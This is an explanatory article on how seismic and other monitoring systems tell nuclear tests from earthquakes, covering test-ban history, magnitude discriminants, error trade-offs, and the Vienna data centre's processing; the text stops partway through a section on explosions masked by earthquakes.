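# Telling attacks from natural events in automated detection and response systems

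## The decision a monitoring system has to make

Governments run several kinds of monitoring system to detect attacks or forbidden weapons tests from the physical traces they leave. Seismometers record shaking ground, infrared satellites pick up the heat of missile launches, air samplers collect bacteria, and radars track aircraft. All of these instruments also respond to things that are neither attacks nor tests, such as earthquakes, sunlight reflected off clouds, soil microbes and friendly planes. For each signal, an analyst, a fixed rule in a computer program or a machine-learning classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples) has to decide what caused it. The answer can determine whether a government orders an inspection, makes a public accusation or launches an interceptor.

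Seismologists have worked on one version of this problem since the late 1950s, when governments first asked them whether they could tell a distant earthquake from a secret nuclear explosion.

### How test-ban monitoring began

People first wanted a nuclear test ban because of fallout. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen-bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva at a Conference of Experts to work out whether anyone could police a ban. The experts had little trouble with explosions in the air and the oceans, but they had measurements from only one underground explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957, with a force of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). They still recommended a world network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to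 identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). New American tests that October cast doubt on these estimates. When scientists from the two sides met again in late 1959, they interpreted the same recordings along national lines (Barth, 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets eventually estimated 3,000, which made a ban look far easier to police.

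The argument over underground tests was never resolved, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a partial ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea. Underground testing stayed legal, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales think the pessimism of those years was largely mistaken. A US government seismologist had testified in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s the true number had turned out to be about zero. The UN General Assembly adopted a complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on 10 September 1996. Its sensor network operates, but the treaty has still not entered into force (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The United States, Russia and China are among the states withholding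 ratification (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

### Four steps from signal to response

A monitoring system detects signals, builds an event out of several of them, identifies the cause, and responds. These four steps fail in different ways.

Detection means picking a signal out of the background. Wind, ocean waves and traffic keep the ground moving all the time. This noise can hide a weak signal, and bursts of it can be mistaken for a signal. A network's detection threshold is the smallest event it can reliably detect, whatever the cause.

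To build an event, an analyst or a program has to work out which signals, at which stations, came from one source, and then where and when that source went off. The location and time comprise four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time), so analysts usually want arrival times from at least four stations. Signals are easy to group wrongly, as the Rainier nuclear test shows. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that the test's signals had reached only 250 miles (about 400 km). After an outcry from scientists, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on one trace from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that this trace held numerous wiggles of similar size within a single day, and that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's. Data from one station could not establish which wiggle came from the test. Software can also group unrelated signals into a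 false event.

Even a correctly grouped event can be located incorrectly. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device, Gnome, in salt in New Mexico, about 350 metres down. Seismic waves turned out to travel at different speeds through different parts of the Earth's crust, and the estimated depth was about 130 km. Nobody can drill that deep, so the location error would have led anyone who trusted the estimate to identify Gnome as an earthquake.

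Identification assigns the cause, and it can mistake an earthquake for an explosion or the reverse. Mining makes identification harder because rock sometimes bursts into a deep tunnel and produces signals like those of a small earthquake, and because a quarry blast is physically so similar to a small nuclear explosion that the usual seismic methods may not tell them apart.

The response comes next, and it can be wrong even when the label is right, because people may ignore a real violation or overreact to a minor one. In Geneva in 1958, the Western delegations wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an on-site inspection. The Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The Western scheme tied action directly to the monitoring system's output, while the Soviet scheme put a political judgement in between. The two sides never resolved this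 difference. By early 1963 they were negotiating over a yearly quota instead, with Kennedy asking for eight to ten inspections on Soviet territory and Khrushchev offering two or three.

A test-ban monitor has days to do all this. A Soviet proposal of February 1960 allowed 48 hours just to show that an event belonged to an earthquake sequence and so needed no inspection. A seismologist who doubts a location can wait for data from more stations or ask another laboratory to repeat the analysis. Governments can take years. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials accused China in February 2026 of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A missile-warning crew has only minutes, because the missiles, if they exist, are already on their way. The crew has to work with roughly what is on the screen, so an error that a test-ban monitor would catch on the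 second day can go unnoticed until after the response.

### Waves, magnitude and yield

An earthquake or an underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave. P waves arrive first, squeezing and stretching the rock along their direction of travel. S waves travel at about half the speed and shake the rock at right angles to their path. Surface waves arrive last. They spread along the Earth's surface and are usually the largest waves at a distant station. The delay between the P and S waves grows with distance, so an analyst can use it to work out how far away the source was, just as the gap between lightning and thunder shows how far away a storm is.

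Explosions and earthquakes produce these waves in different proportions because they move rock differently. A nuclear device releases its energy in less than a microsecond and pushes outward on the surrounding rock with nearly equal force in every direction. In the ideal case, this produces only P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other along a fault over seconds. The slip produces mostly S waves, along with weaker P waves that begin with a push in some directions and a pull in others.

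The experts of 1958 based their only accepted test for telling the two apart on this picture. After an explosion the ground should first move up at every distant station, and after an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. The idea was sound, but the test worked badly because P waves often emerge so gradually from the noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. Theory also proved unreliable in the early 1960s, when seismologists found that some explosions produced strong sideways-shearing waves, which a purely outward push should hardly produce. These waves can arise because real cavities are lopsided and because an explosion can release stress already stored in the rock. According to *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, seismologists came to give little weight to a theoretical discriminant (a measured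 quantity whose values differ between earthquakes and explosions) until it had passed tests on real events.

Magnitude measures the size of an event, and its scale is logarithmic: one unit more means ground motion ten times larger. For P waves the formula is

mb = log(A/T) + B

where A is the greatest vertical movement of the ground in the first few seconds, T is the period of the wave, and B corrects for the distance and depth of the source. The result is the body-wave magnitude, mb. A similar formula applied to surface waves gives the surface-wave magnitude, Ms. Comparing the two became the most successful discriminant for shallow events, because explosions are poor at making surface waves. In one set of American data from 1971, Ms was 0.8 units lower for explosions than for earthquakes with the same mb. On a logarithmic scale that is a factor of more than six.

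Yield is the energy an explosion releases, in tonnes or kilotons of TNT. A one-kiloton explosion packed tightly in hard rock has an mb of about 4.0, but the same magnitude can correspond to yields that differ by a factor of ten, depending on the rock and on how the device sits in it. In 1960 American negotiators proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which they thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. The correct figure later proved to be about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site. A tester can also lower the magnitude by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles it. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served the US Congress, estimated in the 1988 report that decoupling could reduce the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion from 4.0 to around 2.0.

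### Two kinds of error

With two possible causes and two possible labels, there are four outcomes. The word "attack" in the table covers a forbidden test as well.

| | Labelled an attack | Labelled natural or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Really an attack** | Correct identification | Missed attack |
| **Really natural or harmless** | False alarm | Correct dismissal |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the system labels as attacks. The identification probability is the share of real attacks that it labels correctly.

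Suppose analysts reduce the evidence to a single score that tends to be high for explosions and low for earthquakes. The two groups overlap, so some earthquakes score higher than some explosions. Analysts label an event an explosion if its score is above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold identifies more of the real explosions but also mislabels more earthquakes as explosions, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold never reduces both kinds of error. To do that, analysts need better data or a discriminant that separates the two groups more.

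The Office of Technology Assessment supplied numbers for a closely related case, a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Officials put the uncertainty of seismic yield estimates at a factor of two, meaning that about 95 of 100 explosions of exactly 150 kilotons would produce readings between 75 and 300. The innocent event here is a legal test rather than an earthquake, but the same reasoning applies. If every reading above 150 counts as a violation, half of all tests exactly at the limit cause false alarms, while a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being missed. Under the same bell curve, a threshold of 225 reduces false alarms to about one in eight tests at the limit but misses roughly one 300-kiloton test in five. Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely, and a country that fired 20 tests at exactly the legal limit would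 have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one reading of 225 or more. The office compared the problem to traffic policing, where nobody gets a ticket for driving 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone. By that standard, it suggested, a reading would have to reach 180 or 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation was likely.

*Identifying Seismic Events* allows three answers about a seismic event: it was definitely a nuclear explosion, it was possibly one, or its signals clearly have some other cause. Several of the methods can settle the question in only one direction. For example, an event deeper than 15 km is identified as an earthquake, but a shallow event could be either an earthquake or an explosion. The report's *Executive Summary* describes identification as "winnowing", and more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were ruled out at once because they were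 too deep or in an implausible place. Events that remain after every method has been applied are unexplained, and are not necessarily explosions.

The chapter estimated that a network outside the Soviet Union would fail to identify with confidence about 18 of the 180 or so earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 and above on Soviet land each year. The office insisted that this did not give the Soviet Union an opening to cheat, because a violator would have only a one-in-ten chance that a given event would go unidentified. That argument is persuasive if the violator does nothing to hide the explosion, but a violator who decouples it is trying to keep it below magnitude 4.0, where the one-in-ten figure does not apply.

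How strongly an unexplained event suggests an attack also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all examined events that are real attacks. About 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 and above occur each year, and there are no nuclear explosions under a test ban that everyone obeys, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. The Office of Technology Assessment made a related point with a story about a frozen river that two countries have promised not to cross. Marks found on the ice probably have an innocent cause if the ice is thin, the water deep and the far bank worthless, but they are much more likely to be footprints if the ice is thick and there is something valuable on the other side.

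The choice of threshold therefore depends on what people believe about the other side and which error they fear more, and the office treated it as a political decision. It also noticed that the accuracy standard had changed to suit the equipment. In 1974 American officials accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield as adequate for policing the 150-kiloton limit. By 1988 the acceptable factor had become 1.3, and many people suspected this was only because that was the accuracy claimed for a newly proposed method, which used a cable buried next to the device.

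## Sweden's 1971 measurement of false alarms and missed explosions

Ulf Ericsson, of Sweden's Research Institute of National Defence, measured how often comparing surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with body-wave magnitude (mb) produced false alarms and missed explosions. The test-ban data centre in Vienna still uses this comparison. Ericsson presented his results in Oslo on 24 November 1971, at a seminar for the opening of NORSAR, a large array of seismometers in Norway. His estimates of the share of explosions a network could identify ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on where the instruments were and which region's events they recorded.

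### Why earthquakes make stronger surface waves

An appendix to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares recordings made in Pasadena, California, of a nuclear explosion and an earthquake in Nevada. On a local magnitude scale based on rapid shaking, the explosion, Kearsarge, measured 5.6 and the earthquake, at nearby Yucca Mountain, measured 5.7. The earthquake's surface waves were about ten times larger than the explosion's.

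Most of the difference comes from the size of the source and how long it acts. Seismologists measure mb from waves with a period of about one second and Ms from waves with a period of about 20 seconds. An explosion acts abruptly on a small cavity, so it produces relatively more short-period waves than an earthquake, which breaks a much larger fault surface more slowly. *Identifying Seismic Events* compares the discriminant to listening for the balance between basses and contraltos in a choir.

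Stevens and Day (1985), in *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination*, used computer models of earthquakes and explosions to separate four causes of the gap between the two groups. For large events, the difference in wave periods accounted for about 0.5 magnitude units. The way the rock moves added about 0.35 on average, because a slipping fault generates surface waves more efficiently than a uniform outward push. This effect depends on the fault's orientation, so it also scattered the earthquakes by half a unit either way. The third cause was the rock around the source, since dense rock that carries P waves quickly strengthens surface waves relative to P waves. The fourth was an echo, in which part of the P wave travels upward, reflects off the ground surface above the source and interferes with the direct wave. The echo makes large,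 deeply buried explosions easier to identify but can make the comparison unreliable for small, shallow ones.

### Why the contrast weakens for small events

In Stevens and Day's models, the half-unit contribution from wave periods disappeared below mb 4.5. A small earthquake breaks a short fault quickly, so its source is closer to an explosion's in size and duration. Stevens and Day predicted that the method would still separate most earthquakes from explosions, with some overlap at small magnitudes.

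A more practical problem begins at higher magnitudes. As events get smaller, their surface waves become too weak to measure. Basham and Whitham (1971), in *Seismological detection and identification of underground nuclear explosions*, assessed the seismograph stations that 45 countries had reported to the United Nations and estimated that an explosion had to be a full magnitude unit larger than an earthquake before the network could detect its surface waves. The network could detect P waves from explosions of about mb 4.2 to 4.5 in North America, Europe and Asia, but over much of the northern hemisphere it could compare Ms with mb only for explosions of at least mb 5.8 to 6.0. In North America, where surface waves travel efficiently across the continent, the limit was mb 5.0.

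Lacoss (1969), in *LASA Decision Probabilities for Ms-mb and Modified Spectral Ratio*, found a similar problem at LASA, a single large array in Montana. The chance that the comparison could be applied to an explosion fell to zero as magnitude decreased from about mb 5.2 to 4.5. For earthquakes, it fell to zero between about mb 5.0 and 4.0. At mb 4.5, the array could therefore still identify some earthquakes as natural but could not positively identify an explosion.

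If an earthquake of a given mb would have produced visible surface waves and the record shows none, the event was probably an explosion. A Swedish report, *Seismic event identification by negative evidence*, added this reasoning to a decision model and extended the method by about half a magnitude unit for North American events recorded at the Hagfors observatory in Sweden. The inference is less reliable when other events or seismic noise could have hidden the surface waves. Other events hide the surface waves of 10 to 20 per cent of small events, although a second nearby station usually solves the problem. Filson and Bungum (1971) estimated that NORSAR could detect surface waves from explosions of 4 to 16 kilotons in central Asia, and warned that this limit changed over time because seismic noise in Norway varies strongly.

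### One number and one curve

To measure error rates, Ericsson first reduced the two magnitudes to a single number, D. He explained how in a companion paper, *Yield Independent m(M) Discriminants from Networks* (1972). Magnitude readings for the same event vary widely between stations, so he corrected each station's readings and gave more weight to the steadier stations. For 19 Canadian stations recording explosions at Pahute Mesa, part of the Nevada Test Site, he obtained

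Ms = 2.67 + 1.19 log W

mb = 3.49 + 0.93 log W

where W is the yield in kilotons. Multiplying Ms by 0.78 gives it the same slope as mb, so the yield cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Adding a constant makes the average for these explosions zero:

D = 1.40 + 0.78 Ms − mb

An explosion of any size should therefore have a D near zero, while an earthquake, with its stronger surface waves, should have a positive D. Ericsson found that the D of earthquakes hardly depended on their size, so the two groups did not get closer as events became smaller. That seems to conflict with the later models, but only one of his plotted cases went down to about five kilotons, so he had little evidence about the small explosions that are hardest to identify.

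The next step was to choose a decision threshold, C. In Ericsson (1972), *The Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Discriminants*, every event with a D equal to or below C counts as an explosion. Explosions have low scores, so a higher C identifies more of them but also produces more false alarms. Each value of C gives one identification probability and one false-alarm rate. Ericsson called the plot of these pairs for all values of C an identification curve. Radio engineers already called the same graph a "receiver operating characteristic", and it is now a standard way to describe classifiers.

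The curve let Ericsson separate the seismology from the politics. In an earlier paper, *Event identification for test ban control* (1970), he had treated monitoring as a way to deter violations by creating some chance of exposure. Seismologists would supply the curve, and governments would decide how much deterrence they needed and how many false alarms they could accept. Those requirements would mark a point on the same graph, and the system was good enough if the curve passed above and to the left of that point.

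As an illustration, Ericsson chose a point at which the system identifies 10 per cent of explosions and raises one false alarm per 1,000 earthquakes. *Definition and identification of seismic events in the USSR in 1971* lists 180 earthquakes and 19 explosions for that year. At 180 earthquakes a year, that false-alarm rate means one false alarm every five or six years, but the system may miss nine secret explosions out of ten.

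### The same method at different stations

A curve drawn from a few dozen events could look good by luck, so Ericsson calculated a lower limit for each curve, with 99 per cent confidence that the true curve was at least that good. The table gives these limits at one false alarm per 1,000 earthquakes.

| Stations | Explosions | Earthquakes | Identified, with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 in Canada | Yucca Flat, Nevada | US and Mexico, east of 115° W | 12% |
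| Hagfors, Sweden | Nevada Test Site | California and western Mexico | 78% |
| Hagfors, Sweden | Eastern Kazakhstan | Central Asia | about 24% |
| Eight on four continents | Eastern Kazakhstan | Kurile Islands and Kamchatka | close to 100% |
| LASA, Montana | Eastern Kazakhstan | Kurile Islands and Kamchatka | 0.03% |

The Canadian network barely met the illustrative requirement for Nevada, while one Swedish station met it easily from across the Atlantic. The two comparisons had no events in common, and their earthquakes came from different areas, so they don't show that Hagfors was six times better. For the Canadian stations, earthquakes west of 115° W, a line through eastern Nevada, looked even more like the Yucca Flat explosions than those east of it. Ericsson wanted someone to repeat the comparisons with a shared set of events.

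The last two rows differ even more, although both compare explosions in eastern Kazakhstan with earthquakes near the Soviet Union's Pacific coast. The earthquakes averaged a D of 2.04 on the network spread over four continents but only 1.13 at LASA, so the two groups were much closer together at LASA. Ericsson called these numbers somewhat uncertain too, because the event sets differed and the LASA sample contained few explosions.

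He concluded that regional differences rule out any simple statement about how well seismologists can identify explosions worldwide. The evidence supports this even if the individual percentages are unreliable. Each curve applies only to a particular set of stations recording particular source regions, so a government that measured its error rates in Nevada would not know them for Kazakhstan. Builders of machine-learning classifiers call the same problem distribution shift.

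Another speaker at the Oslo seminar found regional differences in P waves alone. Israelson (1972), in *Seismic Identification Using Short Period Hagfors Data*, examined 32 presumed explosions in the Soviet Union and China and 177 earthquakes across Eurasia. Explosions in eastern Kazakhstan produced short, simple signals, while those in the Urals produced much longer ones. On a plot of two P-wave measurements, the one explosion in Xinjiang, in western China, fell among the earthquakes.

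Israelson then had a computer sort the events into five groups: shallow earthquakes, deep earthquakes, and explosions from each of three regions. It identified around 90 per cent of the explosions and misclassified a few per cent of the earthquakes as explosions. The detection rate is far higher than Ericsson's 12 or 24 per cent, but the false-alarm rate is also tens of times higher. With 180 earthquakes a year, it would produce several false alarms annually. Israelson could reduce them by leaving an event unclassified unless the computer gave one group a probability of at least 95 per cent. About a tenth of the events then needed another test, such as the comparison of Ms with mb.

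### What a handful of events can prove

Ericsson also applied his method to a small published data set from Lillehammer, a Norwegian array that operated from 1963 to 1969. His tables list every event, so a reader can follow the whole calculation. The spread in this table is the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average.

| Group | Events | Average D | Spread |
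|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada explosions | 4 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| North American earthquakes | 9 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Soviet explosions | 4 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Kurile-Kamchatka earthquakes | 11 | 1.05 | 0.74 |

The formula for the Nevada comparison was D = 3.44 + 0.54 Ms − mb. (The D values listed beside it actually fit a constant of 3.40, so one of the two contains a misprint.) Ericsson assumed that each group followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On a bell curve, one value in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 spreads below the average. To label only one earthquake in 1,000 as an explosion, an analyst would therefore set

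C = 0.97 − 3.09 × 0.21 ≈ 0.32

This is 0.32 / 0.16 = 2 standard deviations above the average explosion. About 98 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point, so the best estimate is that the system would identify 98 per cent of Nevada explosions. Ericsson's figure at 99 per cent confidence was 14 per cent.

Both figures come from the same 13 events. They differ so widely because C is set by the extreme edge of the earthquake distribution, which nobody had observed. The lowest D among the nine earthquakes was 0.65, so the one-in-1,000 point depends entirely on the bell curve and an estimated spread. If the true spread were 0.35 instead of 0.21, a sample of nine earthquakes would still show a spread of 0.21 or less about 6 per cent of the time. The correct C would then be −0.11, and the system would identify only about a quarter of the explosions. An analyst who kept C at 0.32, unaware of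 the error, would mislabel about three earthquakes in 100 instead of one in 1,000.

The four explosions are also weak evidence. All had a D below 0.32 and so were correctly identified, but a system that identified only 32 per cent of explosions would get four out of four about once in 100 tries. Rare false alarms are even harder to measure by counting. To be 99 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000 without assuming a bell curve, an analyst would need about 4,600 earthquakes in a row without a false alarm. Ericsson warned that his confidence formulas were only approximate for small samples.

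For the Soviet explosions and the Kurile-Kamchatka earthquakes, the same calculation gives

C = 1.05 − 3.09 × 0.74 ≈ −1.24

The explosions have an average D of zero and a spread of only 0.08, so C is now more than 15 spreads below their average and the system would identify essentially no explosions. The published spread of 0.74 looks too large, because the 11 listed values give about 0.5. With the corrected figure, C is still six spreads below the explosions' average.

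Yet in these two samples, the highest D among the explosions was 0.08 and the lowest among the earthquakes was 0.36, so a threshold of 0.2 would have labelled all 15 events correctly. With the published average and spread, about one earthquake in eight would still fall below 0.2 and be labelled an explosion, an error that a test on these 15 events alone would not have shown.

Ericsson did not want readers to put much weight on the Lillehammer numbers. He used them only to conclude that Scandinavian stations had more trouble identifying events in Asia than in North America, which the Hagfors data also supported.

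### Deterrence and automatic responses

Ericsson thought that even 14 per cent could be enough to deter a violation. That depends on how much exposure would harm the government. At a 10 per cent chance of identification, cheating would leave it worse off on average if the harm from exposure were more than nine times the benefit of a successful secret test. A weapons programme may also need several tests. If each of seven tests had an independent 10 per cent chance of being identified, the odds of at least one identification would be slightly better than even, but tests in the same rock, recorded by the same stations, would probably not be independent.

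The uncertainty in the estimates also helps deter tests. A government planning a test near the limit of what Lillehammer could confidently identify would know that the true identification probability could be 14 per cent or 98 per cent, so it could not safely count on the lower figure.

This reasoning is harder to accept when an alarm triggers a response, because the response falls on whoever the system has labelled, guilty or not. Suppose a country with 180 earthquakes a year also carried out one secret test a year. At Ericsson's illustrative point, the system would produce an average of 0.18 false alarms and 0.10 correct ones annually, so nearly two alarms in three would be false. That could be tolerable if an alarm led to an inspection, which would find nothing after an earthquake, but it would be a terrible basis for a military strike. Ericsson's 1970 method partly allowed for this difference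 by setting separate requirements for treaties with and without inspections.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) used identification curves to work out when a government should make an accusation, given its prior beliefs and the harm each kind of mistake would do. If a false accusation does as much harm as a missed violation, the government should accuse when a violation is more than 50 per cent likely. The same rule requires a probability above 99 per cent for a response that, if mistaken, would do 99 times as much harm as a missed violation.

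O'Neill also showed that successful deterrence makes alarms less believable. In one of his examples, a government's old detector catches 30 per cent of violations and gives false alarms 20 per cent of the time, while its replacement catches 76 per cent and gives false alarms 10 per cent of the time. Because the other side knows about the improvement, its probability of cheating drops from 53 to 12 per cent. But the probability that an alarm is genuine also drops, from 63 to 50 per cent. Although the new detector is better for the treaty, a commander with orders to act on each alarm would be wrong about a larger share of them.

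When the threatened punishment is retaliation, false alarms can weaken deterrence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender who faces several possible attackers and receives an unreliable signal about who attacked, or whether anyone did. In their model, reducing false alarms strengthened deterrence, but detecting more attacks could weaken it if the additional attacks were hard to attribute. They found that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance may do best to retaliate less after especially ambiguous attacks.

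They were mainly concerned with cyberattacks, and one of their cases shows how far a response can go before anyone corrects a mistake about who is attacking. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, the US Department of Defense found intruders in military computer networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators initially blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

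A government could respond to these dangers by demanding a much lower false-alarm rate, but Ericsson's Lillehammer figures show that a small data set quickly stops being useful as that rate falls. At about one false alarm per 30,000 earthquakes, the averages and spreads for Nevada still suggest that the system would identify 79 per cent of explosions, but the share he could guarantee with 99 per cent confidence was less than one in 100,000.

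## The test-ban data centre in Vienna

The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna also compares Ms with mb, but only near the end of a long series of processing steps, and an explosion can be lost before then. Its data come from the International Monitoring System (IMS), the sensor network that the 1996 test-ban treaty created. Of the 241 stations planned for seismic waves, underwater sound and infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), 220 had been certified, according to *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, a 2025 review of the centre's first 25 years by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham. Software turns the recordings into a list of events, and analysts correct the list. Another program then sets aside the events that are clearly not nuclear tests, but the centre never labels an event a nuclear explosion.

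### From a vibration to a list of events

On 9 October 2006, about 20 minutes after North Korea's first nuclear test, a P wave reached a seismometer at San Ignacio in Bolivia. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, used this recording to illustrate the first step of the centre's processing. The signal stood out much more clearly from the noise after software removed all vibrations except those of one to two cycles per second.

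The software works through each seismic station's data in ten-minute blocks. It masks gaps and spikes, then filters the trace into several frequency bands. In each band it keeps two running averages of the ground motion, a short-term average (STA) over about one second and a long-term average (LTA) over about 60 seconds, and divides one by the other:

signal-to-noise ratio = STA / LTA

The software records a detection when the ratio exceeds a preset threshold. For vertical motion at a typical single station, the threshold ranges from 3.5 for slow vibrations to 6 for fast ones. The detector responds to any burst of energy, whatever its shape. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considers this both a strength and a weakness, because the detector works on any signal but ignores most of the differences between signals.

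Many stations are arrays, which are groups of seismometers. Software shifts their traces in time and adds them together, which strengthens the signal and partly cancels the noise. In theory, 16 seismometers improve the signal-to-noise ratio fourfold (the square root of 16), although real arrays gain less. An array also gives a good estimate of a wave's direction and its slowness, the inverse of its speed across the ground. P waves from distant events arrive more steeply and have a lower slowness, so slowness helps to indicate the distance to the source.

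A program called Global Association then searches for locations and times worldwide that would explain detections at several stations. It issues an automatic list of events about one hour after the signals arrive, and improved lists after about three and six hours. The later lists also use data from auxiliary stations, which send recordings only when the centre asks for them.

In *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2009), Procopio, Young and Lewis examined the centre's archive from 1999 onwards and found 45 million detections, of which the software had used only 9 per cent in its final automatic event lists. This imbalance is deliberate, because missing an important signal is far worse than recording a useless one.

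Analysts review the six-hour list, deleting false events, correcting real ones and searching for any the software missed. Much of the work is correcting individual signals. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations* that in 2023 analysts changed the arrival time of about 42 per cent of signals and the wave type of about 33 per cent. The corrected list becomes the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 2012 the centre aimed to publish the bulletin within ten days, a target that falls to 48 hours once the treaty enters into force.

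### What an event needs to enter the bulletin

The centre uses a points system to decide which events to publish. Each signal that helps to locate an event adds points for its arrival time, direction and slowness.

| Signal | Time | Direction | Slowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First P wave at an array | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First P wave at a single station | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Later wave at an array | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
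| Later wave at a single station | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Underwater sound | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Infrasound | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

An event needs 3.55 points for the automatic lists and 4.6 for the reviewed bulletin, which also requires detection by at least three primary stations. Auxiliary stations can improve the location estimate but add no points.

A P wave with all three measurements is worth 1.8 points at an array and 1.4 at a single station. Two arrays give 3.6 points, just enough for an automatic event. One array and two single stations give 4.6, the minimum for the bulletin. Three single stations give 4.2, so the event stays out of the bulletin unless analysts find another usable signal, such as an S wave at one of them.

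These rules date from the mid-1990s and were meant mainly to limit the analysts' workload, according to *Role of 'Event Definition Criteria' in Compromising the Improvement* (2013). They now exclude many events that analysts have confirmed. In *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products*, Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2025) compared the bulletin with the Late Event Bulletin, a fuller list of every event the analysts save. The centre published 23,082 of the 24,114 events saved in 2002, and 34,849 of the 47,553 saved in 2024. The excluded share rose from about 4.5 per cent to 26.5 per cent.

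Nikolova and Spiliopoulos found that events are usually excluded because they lack a third primary station. Among excluded events with at least 3.5 points, 70 per cent scored between 3.6 and 3.7, which is what two arrays produce. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos proposed accepting events from two primary stations if they had more than 3.5 points and the location's area of uncertainty was smaller than 10,000 square kilometres. This would enlarge the bulletin by about 10 to 17 per cent. Until the rules change, the absence of an event from the bulletin is weak evidence that none occurred, especially a small one.

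### False events and missed events

Procopio and colleagues measured the software's errors by comparing its final automatic list with the reviewed bulletin over nearly 11 years. The software proposed 421,244 events, about 118 a day. Analysts rejected 53 per cent of them and added 30,606 events that the software had missed, which made up 13 per cent of all the events they approved. These proportions changed little from year to year.

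The 53 per cent is the share of proposed events that failed review. It is not a false-alarm rate, which would also have to include the uncountable times the software correctly built no event. Some rejected events may also have been real. Analysts rejected 85 per cent of the two-station events on the final automatic list, but they could not add such an event to the bulletin unless they found a third station that had detected it.

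Real earthquakes cluster along tectonic plate boundaries, while the rejected events were often far from any boundary. An unreviewed list would therefore show events in quiet regions, where an unexplained tremor would seem most suspicious.

Procopio and colleagues tried to automate some of the review by training classifiers to predict which automatic events analysts would reject. They trained the classifiers on half of the events and tested them on the other half. A simple rule that rejected any event located from four or fewer signals was right 77 per cent of the time. The best classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), used 18 measurements and was right 83 per cent of the time. It misclassified 16 to 18 per cent of both real and false events, so it would have discarded about one real event in six. In another version of the paper, Procopio and colleagues concluded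 that this was not good enough to use. Discarding a real event could mean missing a nuclear test, which is worse than losing a few minutes of an analyst's time to a false one.

Analysts now add a larger share of the bulletin than they did in 2009. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, a 2025 conference paper by Ali and Alamneh, reports that searches for missed events contributed about 17 per cent of the final bulletin, with a range of 17 to 21 per cent. Most of these events were below magnitude 4.0. Kitov reports that only about 60 per cent of reviewed events started from the automatic list, which leaves 40 per cent from other sources, about twice the share that Ali and Alamneh attribute to searching. The two counts probably define an added event differently.

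Analysts now have better ways to find events the software missed, so the rise from 13 per cent does not prove that the software got worse. Since 2017 the centre has also run NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that uses a probability model to suggest likely events. Analysts can call up its suggestions while they search, and the centre plans to make NET-VISA the main program for building events. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos expect the switch to widen the gap between confirmed and published events, because NET-VISA makes more use of auxiliary stations, whose signals earn no points.

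Even the analysts' list is incomplete. In several experiments, researchers searched the same recordings for signals that resembled those of earlier events nearby. Analysts who reviewed the results found 50 to 70 per cent more events that met the bulletin's rules, according to Kitov, who has worked on this method for years. The software must therefore miss a larger share of events than any comparison with the bulletin can show.

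### Explosions hidden by earthquakes

An event is also easy to miss while another is shaking the ground. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, measured this effect with a correlator, a detector that compares a stored recording of a known explosion with each stretch of new data. They added explosion signals from Nevada to recordings from NVAR, an array in the same state. Some of the recordings contained earthquake waves, and others had no known earthquakes.

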